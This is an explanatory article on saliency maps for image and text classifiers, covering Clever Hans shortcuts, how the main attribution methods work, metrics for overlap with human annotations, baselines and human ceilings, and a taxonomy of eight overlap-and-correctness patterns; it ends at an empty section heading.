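# Comparing Human and Model Reasoning with Saliency Maps

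## Saliency maps and what comparing them with human judgement can show

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The parts are pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph, and words in a text. Researchers use these maps to inspect classifiers, and some also measure how closely a map agrees with the parts of the same input that a person marked as important. They make this comparison mainly because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

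The best-known case is a horse detector. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises many small patches of an image in one long list of numbers and uses the list to classify the image. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks horse photographs above the rest) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier, according to the paper's preprint. But the network's saliency map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where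 about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a small copyright tag. When the researchers cut the tag away, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened markedly, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The tag is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no real connection to it. Researchers call relying on such cues Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

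No test score on PASCAL VOC could have exposed the fault. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from the same collection, where horse photographs also carry the tag, so a classifier that responds to the tag gets those photographs right. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. A spurious cue can even raise the score. In an experiment in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to only the "happy" recordings in a set of emotional speech, and the AUC for "happy" (the chance that the model ranks a random happy recording above a random other one) rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

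*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) measured how a classifier performs when a cue it relied on disappears. The classifier was trained to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on held-back messages. But the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. On web pages that the researchers gathered separately, 819 for each class, the classifier scored 57.3%, not far above guessing. A second version, trained without many of the words that would not carry over, scored lower on the held-back messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). A developer who compared the two only on held-back messages would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

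Data from elsewhere can reveal the fault, but only if somebody collects it and it happens to break the correlation the model relies on. The problem also affects recent models and datasets. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a classifier for Alzheimer's disease that reached nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments of recordings alone, and the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists cases in medical imaging, language models and sensor networks. A saliency map offers another way to find the fault, because it can highlight the corner of the photograph even if nobody suspected it beforehand.

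### How the main methods compute a map

A saliency method takes a model and one input and returns a score for each feature of that input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method makes assumptions. To score how much a feature mattered, a method has to choose what to compare it against, and methods differ considerably in this choice.

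Plain gradients compare the input with a very slightly altered version of itself. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class score, such as "horse", with respect to every pixel. The derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed a little. One backward pass through the network, an operation also used in training, computes all the derivatives. For a colour image, they kept the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels. They justified the method by arguing that the network behaves roughly like a linear function close to any given image, and that the size of a weight in a linear function shows the importance of its pixel.

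The gradient goes wrong where the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

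score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

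*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network. Convolutional image networks compute a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer, and averages that gradient over the grid to get one weight per map. It then sums the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The resulting saliency map is specific to the class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covers the cat. The map is also blurry, because it is enlarged to the size of the image from a coarse grid, which had 14 × 14 cells for the networks in the study.

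LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the formula is limited to a small number of patches. Each patch's coefficient is its saliency score. Because the greyed-out patches are chosen at random, two runs on the same image can give noticeably different maps, as Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) note in *Saliency Cards*, a guide to choosing among such methods.

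Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) returns sets of features that are each enough on their own to support the model's decision, whereas the other methods return graded scores. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for a smallest set of features that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when an average value replaces everything else. Trying every set is infeasible, so the procedure first masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least, until none remain. It then restores them in reverse order and stops when the output reaches the threshold again. It sets that group aside and repeats the search on the remaining features until they can no longer support the decision. For one enthusiastic beer review, SIS found three separate groups of words, each sufficient for a positive prediction about the beer's aroma.

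A saliency score measures how an input word bears on the output, whereas an attention weight is part of the computation and sets how much of a word's internal representation the network mixes in at a certain step. Attention weights can look like a ready-made saliency map because many language models compute one for each input word. But the two can differ, because a word can also affect the output by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network with attention, a word can also act through the memory cell and the recurrent state. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe that people who present attention as an explanation usually want to know which words were most relevant to a prediction. They see no compelling reason to use attention for this, since saliency methods address the question directly.

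### One input at a time

All five methods describe a single decision. That is enough for someone who wants to understand that decision, but a developer mostly wants to understand the model. Because a dataset may hold millions of inputs, the analyst looks at a few maps and generalises. With the horse detector, if a fifth of the horse photographs carry the tag, an analyst who draws five at random has about a one in three chance of seeing no tag (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The analyst is much more likely to miss a rarer cue.

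Choosing the inputs by hand creates a different problem, because the choice may determine the result. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any maps, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that maps help, but the researchers had picked the ten photographs to include one husky on snow and one wolf without it. If the students had seen only the eight typical photographs, more of them might have trusted the classifier.

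Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and still missed a fault in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. The network identified aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the image, which tends to be a uniform blue in aeroplane photographs. The researchers found the fault only with a program that shrinks the maps to a common size, groups similar ones, and shows the groups to a person. For horses, the same program sorted the Fisher vector classifier's decisions into four groups: one for the horse and rider, one for hurdles and other riding scenery, and two for the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

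Grouping needs no human data, though a person still has to judge whether each group is acceptable. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) start with human judgement in *Shared Interest*. They write that reading maps one by one leads to "ad hoc or cherry-picked analysis". They compare each map with the region or words that a human annotator marked in the same input, and score how well the two agree. An analyst can then use those scores, and whether the model was right, to sort a whole dataset into what they describe as eight recurring patterns. In the horse case, a photograph that the classifier labels correctly while its map stays in the corner would have almost no overlap with a box around the horse. All such photographs would appear at the top of one list, so an analyst could find them without already suspecting the copyright tags. The method requires human annotations, which research datasets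 sometimes include and real-world data rarely do.

### A thin sense of "reasoning"

Boggust and colleagues describe the comparison as one between model reasoning and human reasoning. "Reasoning" here means only the features that mattered to the model's output and the features that a person marked. Neither set includes the steps from the features to the answer. Boggust told MIT News, for its article *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?*, that at one end of the scale the model "made the decision for the exact same reason a human did". But perfect overlap shows only that the same region mattered to both.

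A small example shows the difference between where and how. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂). Sundararajan and colleagues show that with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. A model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ gets the same scores, so the two maps are identical. But if x₂ drops to 0, the min model's output falls to 0 while the other model's stays at 1.

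This problem extends beyond one function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that for any method with completeness and linearity (the map of a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their maps), infinitely many pairs of models share a map but respond to changed inputs in arbitrarily different ways. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gives a more practical example, in which a molecule may bind to a site only if certain atoms and certain bonds occur together. Separate importance scores cannot represent that requirement. Carter and colleagues acknowledge the limit, writing that their subsets "merely point to the relevant information" and do not summarise the operations inside the model. A map can therefore show where the important features are, relative to the comparison that the method makes, but not how the model combines them.

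A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model used, plausible if it looks right to people, and stable if it changes little when nothing relevant to the model's decision has changed. The map that highlighted the copyright tag for the Fisher vector horse classifier was implausible, but the cut-and-paste experiments suggest that it was faithful. A map that neatly outlined the horse for the same classifier would have been plausible but misleading. Overlap with human marks measures something close to plausibility, and it is evidence about the model only if the map is also faithful.

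Interpreting an overlap score as agreement between a model's reasoning and a person's assumes that the annotation represents human reasoning and that the saliency map is both stable and faithful. The first assumption is doubtful because a box around a dog records only where the dog is. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that a person may need only the face to recognise a dog, or may need the surrounding ice rink to recognise a hockey puck. Stability and faithfulness depend on the saliency method, and researchers have documented failures of both. A low score on a correct answer could therefore come from a spurious cue, a box that includes more than anyone needs, or a defective map, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

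## Measuring the overlap between a saliency map and a human annotation

An overlap score compares two sets of features from the same input. The saliency set, S, contains the features that score above a chosen threshold in the saliency map. The human set, G, contains the features marked as important by a person or in a dataset. G might be the pixels inside a box around a horse in a photograph, or the words in a beer review's sentence about aroma.

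Boggust and colleagues use three scores, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

GTC = |G ∩ S| / |G|

SC = |G ∩ S| / |S|

The vertical bars mean the number of features in a set, G ∩ S is the set of features in both G and S, and G ∪ S is the set of features in at least one of them. IoU stands for intersection over union and is also called the Jaccard index. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the human set that is also in the saliency set. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the saliency set that is also in the human set. In machine learning, GTC is called recall and SC is called precision.

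Suppose a person marks 20 pixels in a 100-pixel image and the saliency set contains 10, with 8 pixels in both. SC is 8/10 = 0.80, so most of the salient pixels lie inside the marked region. GTC is 8/20 = 0.40, so the saliency set misses more than half of that region. Together, the two sets cover 20 + 10 − 8 = 22 pixels, so IoU is 8/22, or about 0.36.

That last count leads to a relation between the three scores. Adding |G| and |S| counts the shared features twice, so |G ∪ S| = |G| + |S| − |G ∩ S|. Dividing both sides by |G ∩ S| gives

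1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1

In the example, 1/0.40 + 1/0.80 − 1 = 2.75, and 1/2.75 is again 0.36. Any two of the scores therefore determine the third if the sets share at least one feature. If they share none, all three scores are zero. It also follows that IoU cannot exceed the smaller of GTC and SC, which is why Boggust and colleagues call it the strictest of the three.

A high IoU requires both GTC and SC to be high, but a low IoU can have different causes. Suppose a second map of the same image has a saliency set of 55 pixels, including all 20 that the person marked. Its IoU is 20/55, the same as the first map's 8/22, but its GTC is 1.00 and its SC is 0.36, compared with 0.40 and 0.80 for the first map. IoU alone doesn't show that the first map picks out a small part of the object while the second spreads over more than half of the image.

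### What a random map would score

None of these numbers means much without knowing what a useless map would get. Suppose S is a random selection from the N pixels of an image. Each selected pixel has a probability of |G|/N of falling inside G, so the expected SC is |G|/N. Each pixel of G has a probability of |S|/N of being in the selection, so the expected GTC is |S|/N. For the 100-pixel image these come to 0.20 and 0.10. The observed scores of 0.80 and 0.40 are both four times as high. (The two ratios are always equal, since each works out as N|G ∩ S| / (|G||S|).)

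But if the box fills 60% of the image, a random map gets an SC of 0.6 on average, so an SC of 0.80 is only a third better than chance. A map that highlights the entire image gets a GTC of 1 and an IoU of 0.6. The IoU expected by chance has no equally simple formula, but it is about 0.07 for the sizes in the example and rises with the size of either set.

The same shift in position lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a square of 4 × 4 pixels shifts sideways by one pixel, its IoU with the original position is 12/20 = 0.60. For a square of 40 × 40 pixels, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.95. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which measures agreement between people who annotate images, explains why this makes a single cut-off hard to choose. A strict cut-off discards valid annotations of small objects, while a lenient one counts chance overlap on large objects as agreement.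 Object size also affects the average IoU over a dataset, so it helps to report results separately by size, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) does for a new method related to Grad-CAM.

### Turning graded scores into a set

Some saliency methods, such as Sufficient Input Subsets, return a set of salient features directly. For methods that return graded scores, someone has to choose a cutoff for what counts as salient. Boggust and colleagues do this in three ways.

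For plain gradients, they keep every pixel whose score is more than one standard deviation above the image's mean, so the size of S can vary with the spread of the scores. For LIME, they always take the five image patches that contributed most to the prediction. For Integrated Gradients on beer reviews, they add words in order of score until the model, given only those words, makes its original prediction with 85% confidence. This third approach has the advantage of tying the cut-off to the model's behaviour, but it requires running the model repeatedly on each input and choosing what to put in place of the missing words.

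In an appendix, Boggust and colleagues compare cut-offs on photographs of vehicles, using seven saliency methods. The cut-offs include the mean score, one and two standard deviations above it, and shares of the pixels from the top 5% to the top 75%. As the cut-off became stricter, SC rose while GTC and IoU fell. GTC had to fall because removing pixels from S can only reduce how much of the box it covers. SC rises if the most salient pixels are also the most likely to be inside the box.

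IoU can rise or fall as S grows. If a perfect map ranks all 20 pixels of G above the other 80, the top 10 pixels give an IoU of 0.5, the top 20 give 1, and the top 40 give 0.5 again. IoU peaks for a good map when S is about as large as G, but for a random map it keeps growing with S. If the box fills 60% of the image, a random tenth of the pixels has an IoU of about 0.09 with it and a random three-quarters has about 0.50, so a loose cut-off can make a worthless map look reasonably good.

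Fixing the number of features causes a further problem when objects differ in size. If S is always the top 5% of pixels and the object covers 60% of the image, GTC and IoU are only 0.08 even when every pixel in S lies on the object. Boggust and colleagues consider such cut-offs acceptable when the human sets are all of similar size, as in normalised medical images. Otherwise they prefer a cut-off based on the saliency scores or on the model's behaviour.

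The score also depends on the saliency method. Grad-CAM highlights connected regions, which often score higher than the scattered dots produced by plain gradients. A connected region on a dog fills more of the box than scattered dots on the same dog, regardless of which map better reflects the model. Boggust and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores across saliency methods or cut-offs. Whether an IoU of 0.4 is high or low has to be judged from the distribution of scores for the particular combination in use.

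Changing the cut-off can reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, the new method had the best IoU at cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.7. At 0.7, only the area right around each map's peak remained, and the new method's compact maps covered less of the box than the broader maps of the other methods.

Some researchers respond by using many cut-offs. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, computes IoU at 19 evenly spaced cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95, and takes the area under the resulting curve. This prevents anyone from choosing the cut-off that favours their method, but the result still depends on how the scores are spread. If one pixel has a far higher score than all the others, rescaling pushes the rest towards zero, and almost no pixels remain at most of the cut-offs. The maximum area is 0.9 rather than 1 because the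 cut-offs run only from 0.05 to 0.95.

Other reports use the best IoU over all cut-offs, or the mean. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out that these measure different things even though they use the same formula. A fixed cut-off describes performance at one setting, the maximum describes the best case, and the mean describes robustness to the choice of cut-off. Readers can't tell from the label "IoU" alone which of these a paper has computed.

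### Scores that avoid the cut-off

The pointing game avoids the problem by using only one pixel, the highest point of the map. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) count a hit if that point falls on any marked object of the right category, and a miss otherwise. The score is the percentage of hits, averaged over categories. They also widened every marked region by 15 pixels to be fair to methods with very coarse maps. This makes the test much more lenient for small objects, since a square of 20 × 20 pixels becomes a target of 50 × 50, about six times the area.

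The pointing game checks only whether a saliency map's maximum falls inside the human annotation. A map that highlights only a dog's nose scores a hit, and so does one that covers the dog, the sofa and the wall, as long as its maximum is on the dog. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) uses the pointing game alongside IoU because IoU penalises a model that relies on only part of the object, and the pointing game does not. But one stray pixel with an extreme score can turn a hit into a miss, while it hardly affects IoU.

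One version of a saliency method can beat another in the pointing game but do worse on IoU, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tested two versions of their own method on the same classifier. The plain version maps the evidence for a category such as "elephant", and the contrastive version subtracts the evidence for "not elephant". In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, the contrastive version scored 85.1% and the plain one 79.3%. The researchers then drew a box around the salient region in ImageNet photographs and counted an error when its IoU with the true box was below 0.5. On this test, the contrastive version was wrong 57.0% of the time and the plain one 38.7%. A badly chosen cut-off for the salient region is unlikely to be the reason, because they tuned it separately for each version. They explain this by saying that the contrastive map usually highlights only an object's most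 distinctive part, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations between the two scores from 0.09 to 0.85, depending on the saliency method.

Another option is to use all the scores and ask what share of their total lies inside G:

share inside = (sum of the scores of pixels in G) / (sum of the scores of all pixels)

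*Score-CAM* (2019) calls this the energy-based pointing game, and the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) lists it as relevance mass accuracy. It works like SC with each pixel weighted by its score, so the two are identical for a map whose scores are all 0 or 1. Both have a chance level of |G|/N, since a uniform map puts that fraction of its total inside G. The formula assumes that no score is negative, so an analyst has to drop or convert negative scores first.

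This measure is higher for concentrated maps, and a faint background can lower it a lot. Suppose a map gives each of the 20 pixels in G a score of 1 and each of the other 80 a score of 0.25. The totals inside and outside G are both 20, so the share inside is only 0.5, even though any cut-off between 0.25 and 1 would recover G perfectly. The measure also doesn't account for how much of G the map covers, so a map with all its weight on one pixel of G gets the maximum value of 1.

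Relevance rank accuracy, which the same survey describes, does not have the background problem because it uses only the order of the scores. It selects the highest-scoring pixels, as many as G contains, and reports the share that falls inside G. Since S and G are then the same size, SC and GTC are equal, and the map with the faint background scores 1. But the result still depends on the size of the object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested saliency methods on questions about computer-generated scenes, where the position of every object is known. In one of its tests, Integrated Gradients had a mean rank accuracy of 0.53 over all correctly answered questions and 0.65 over those with more than 1,000 pixels in the marked region. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that works backwards through the network, had a mean of 0.72 over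 all correctly answered questions and only 0.73 over those with the larger regions.

### Comparing a map with where people look

The pointing game and the share inside still need a marked region. Eye-tracking instead records fixations, the points where a person's gaze came to rest. Researchers often blur these into a smooth map and compare it with the model's map pixel by pixel.

The measures for comparing a saliency map with a human annotation come from a neighbouring field, where a "saliency model" is a program that predicts where people will look. Such a program doesn't explain a classifier, but the mathematics of comparing two maps is the same. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight of these measures in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, using 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. Below, P is the model's map and Q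 is the human map.

Pearson correlation asks whether P is high where Q is high:

r = covariance(P, Q) / (standard deviation of P × standard deviation of Q)

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Brightening a map or increasing its contrast leaves the correlation unchanged. Highlighting too much and highlighting too little affect the score equally, and it doesn't show which has happened. In the 100-pixel example, the correlation is 0.50 when each map is set to 1 inside its region (S or G) and 0 elsewhere.

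Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation. Only the order of the scores matters, so one extreme pixel cannot dominate the result. However, every pixel's rank counts. A 256 × 256 map has 65,536 pixels, most of which are usually background that mattered to neither the person nor the model, and the order of those pixels can raise or lower the correlation considerably.

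Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the fixations without blurring them. It subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and averages the result over the fixated pixels:

NSS = average over fixated pixels of (Pᵢ − mean of P) / (standard deviation of P)

An NSS of 0 is chance level, and an NSS of 1 means that the map's average value at the places people looked is one standard deviation above its overall mean. If we treat the 20 pixels of G in the example as fixations, S has an NSS of exactly 1. Highlighting places where nobody looked lowers the score because it raises the map's mean.

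Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats both maps as probability distributions, after scaling each so that its values add up to 1:

KL = Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

Identical maps score 0, and higher values mean worse agreement, with no upper limit. Dividing by Pᵢ makes the measure extremely sensitive to omissions. The term is infinite wherever people looked and the map has a value of zero, so researchers add a tiny constant. In the 100-pixel example, S misses 12 of the 20 marked pixels, and the divergence is enormous even though the other measures show moderate agreement. The similarity score (SIM) is a related but less severe measure. It also scales both maps to add up to 1, then sums the smaller of the two values at each pixel, which gives 0.40 for the example.

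Bylinskii and colleagues tested how sensitive the metrics are to zeros by scoring a copy of the human map in which they had set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. Pearson correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.85 and NSS from 3.29 to 2.66. KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map. For saliency maps with many exact zeros, such as those from Grad-CAM, a bad KL score may therefore reflect the zeros more than any disagreement about where the important parts are.

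Measures that avoid a cut-off still involve arbitrary choices, such as how much to blur the fixations. SIM in particular drops sharply when the two maps are blurred by different amounts. When Bylinskii and colleagues ranked programs that predict gaze, Pearson correlation, NSS and SIM gave broadly similar rankings, while KL divergence gave a noticeably different one. It helps to report several measures side by side. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) reports five.

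### Scores for text

With text, the features are words or tokens (words and pieces of words), and G is the evidence an annotator highlighted, which researchers call a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with human rationales, for tasks such as judging film reviews and checking claims against a source, and proposed three scores for agreement with those rationales.

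Token F1 combines precision and recall, which are SC and GTC under other names:

F1 = 2 × SC × GTC / (SC + GTC)

For the numbers in the 100-pixel example, this gives 0.53. On a single input, F1 adds no information to IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The two scores therefore always rank inputs in the same order, and F1 is higher except when both are 0 or 1.

IOU F1 compares whole passages. A passage that the model selects counts as a match if its IoU with some human passage is above 0.5, and the F1 score is computed from the matches. This tolerates small disagreements about where a passage begins and ends, but the score changes abruptly at the threshold. If a person highlights ten words in a row and the model selects six of them, the IoU is 0.6 and the passage matches. If the model selects five, the IoU is 0.5 and the passage does not match, although token F1 would only fall from 0.75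 to 0.67.

The third score, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), is for methods that give each token a graded score. It is computed by lowering the cut-off from the highest token score to the lowest, plotting precision against recall, and taking the area under the curve. AUPRC depends only on how the method ranks the tokens, and it is high when the highlighted tokens rank above the others. A random ranking gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of tokens that the annotator highlighted, so the chance level again depends on the size of G.

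All three scores assume that the annotator highlighted all the relevant evidence, but many annotators stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. If a film review contains four negative sentences and the annotator marked only one, a model that relied on a different one scores zero. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete annotations for some of the datasets partly to address this.

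### A centre baseline and a human ceiling

Chance is too easy a standard for photographs. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, and viewers tend to look there anyway. A map that always highlights the centre can therefore score well without using a model or the image.

Zhang and colleagues included this baseline in the pointing game. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007. On one of their three classifiers, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1%, slightly below the baseline, and plain gradients scored 78.6%, only about nine points above it. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the centre scored 27.7%. It scored 42.6% on a harder subset of PASCAL VOC, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. An analyst who uses IoU, GTC or SC can create a similar baseline by scoring a patch in the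 middle of each image with as many pixels as S.

The upper reference point for an overlap score is the human ceiling, which is how much people agree with each other. If two people looking at the same photograph only partly agree, it makes little sense to expect a model to agree perfectly with either. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found little overlap between human highlights and machine saliency maps in a question-answering task. Such a result counts against the maps only to the extent that people's highlights overlap more with each other than with the maps.

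Bylinskii and colleagues computed both reference points for gaze. The centre-only map below is a smooth bump in the middle of the image. The "one observer" column gives the average score when one person's fixations are used to predict everyone else's. For the last column, they measured how well the fixations of groups of up to 19 people predicted those of other groups of the same size, then extrapolated to groups of unlimited size.

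| Measure | Uniform map | Centre-only map | One observer | Unlimited observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| NSS | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.65 | 3.29 |
| SIM | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 2.09 | 1.24 | 6.19 | 0 |

A Pearson correlation of 0.40 would be well above chance but barely better than the score of a baseline map that peaks at the centre of the image. By SIM, this centre baseline predicts people's gaze better than another person's fixations do. By KL divergence, one person's fixation map scores worse than a uniform map, because the few fixations leave most of the image at nearly zero. Neither SIM nor KL divergence is a good choice for comparing a model with a single viewer.

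Another baseline is the human map from a different photograph. It reflects general habits of human gaze, including the tendency to look at the centre, but nothing specific to the image being tested. It reached a Pearson correlation of 0.20, so it is easier to beat than the centre-only map, which reached 0.38. Researchers can also correct for these habits in the score itself. The shuffled AUC, for example, measures how well a map distinguishes the places where people looked in this image from the places where they looked in others. The centre-only map scores 0.51 on this measure, where chance is 0.50.

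The ceiling on a model's score depends on whether it is compared with one person or with many. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) used Spearman correlation to compare the attention weights of image-captioning models with the gaze of 49 people. In a task about what someone in the picture was paying attention to, one model correlated at 0.243 with the average participant. Pairs of participants correlated at only 0.272, and on this basis the model reached 88.8% of the human level.

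However, a model can score above this ceiling, because two people's maps differ partly through noise that a model's map need not contain. Suppose each person's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise. If two people's maps correlate at r, the shared pattern correlates with each person's map at √r, which for 0.272 is about 0.52. By that standard, the same model is less than halfway to the best possible score. A percentage of the human ceiling is therefore meaningful only if the researchers explain how they computed the ceiling.

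The same caution applies to text. In ERASER, the token F1 between people ranged from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for checking claims, so a model with an F1 of 0.60 would be close to the human level on the first dataset and far below it on the second. But for the Wikipedia questions, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of three annotators with the majority vote of all three. That majority included the annotator's own vote, so the agreement looks somewhat higher than it would with an independent annotator.

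## Eight recurring patterns defined by overlap and correctness

Boggust and colleagues name eight patterns by combining the overlap scores with whether the model's answer is correct. Correctness matters because it changes what a low overlap score means. A classifier that labels a snowmobile correctly while its saliency map covers only the rider's helmet is using a shortcut that happens to work. One that wrongly answers "arctic fox" because of the snow has made a mistake by using a similar shortcut.

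They identified the patterns by applying the scores to an image model and a text model. The image model was ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and they computed its saliency maps with LIME. The text model was a recurrent network that read beer reviews and predicted how highly the reviewer had rated one aspect of the beer, such as its aroma. They computed its saliency maps with Integrated Gradients. They report that the same patterns occurred in both domains.

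| Pattern | Overlap | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | IoU high | Right | The map for a trailer truck covers almost the whole box around it |
| Sufficient subset | SC high, GTC low | Right | "Complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla" are enough to predict a high aroma rating |
| Sufficient context | IoU low | Right | The map for a snowmobile highlights the helmet |
| Context dependent | GTC high, SC low | Right | The map for a streetcar covers the streetcar and the tracks |
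| Confuser | IoU high | Wrong | The model answers "motor scooter" for a photograph labelled "moped" |
| Insufficient subset | SC high, GTC low | Wrong | The model relies on "vague" and "odor" and misses the praise in the same sentence |
| Distractor | IoU low | Wrong | The model relies on "metal" and "corn", which are outside the sentence about aroma |
| Context confusion | GTC high, SC low | Wrong | The model answers "harvester" for a trailer truck beside a field |

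The eight patterns come from four overlap conditions, each with one name for correct predictions and another for incorrect ones. For the beer reviews, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, so Boggust and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within 0.05 of the reviewer's rating. In the insufficient subset example, the prediction was incorrect because the model predicted 0.3 and the reviewer gave 0.6.

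When the answer is wrong, the saliency map is for the category that the model predicted, while the human set marks the object that the label names. In the harvester example, the map highlights what supported "harvester", and the box surrounds the truck. A map for "trailer truck" in the same photograph might stay on the truck, which would put the photograph under a different pattern. Anyone who applies the definitions therefore has to choose either the predicted or the labeled category and use it throughout.

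Some of the wrong answers come from faults in the dataset. "Motor scooter" is a reasonable answer when the label is "moped", and Boggust and colleagues describe such ambiguous labels as a known problem with ImageNet. In another of their examples, the model answered "pickup" for a truck clearing snow, which ImageNet labels "snowplow". A distractor can also arise through no fault of the model, since a photograph may contain two objects while the label names only one. If the model names the other, its saliency map will lie outside the box and its answer will count as wrong.

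Correct predictions also need careful interpretation. The sufficient context pattern would include the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but it also includes cases where the surroundings are good evidence, such as train tracks, which make a locomotive more likely. Boggust and colleagues treat the pattern as a reason to look further. For the snowmobile, they suggest checking photographs of snowmobiles and of helmets separately to see whether the model depends rigidly on the helmet.

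Two of the names also use the word "sufficient", which isn't justified for some of the maps. The threshold for the beer reviews kept enough words for the model to repeat its prediction from them alone, so the four words about chocolate and vanilla were literally sufficient. The threshold for the photographs kept LIME's top five patches without checking whether the model could repeat its prediction from them. The helmet may have been enough for "snowmobile", or the model may also have needed weaker evidence from patches outside the top five. Greying out everything except the five patches and running the model again would show whether it needed the others.

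In an appendix, Boggust and colleagues find an example of every pattern with each of six saliency methods other than LIME. The four overlap conditions cover a large part of the possible scores, and each includes both right and wrong answers. Even a fairly poor saliency method would therefore probably produce at least one example of every pattern in a big enough collection of photographs. The examples show that the names can be applied widely, but they don't establish that models have eight distinct tendencies or how common any of them is.

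### Where the definitions overlap

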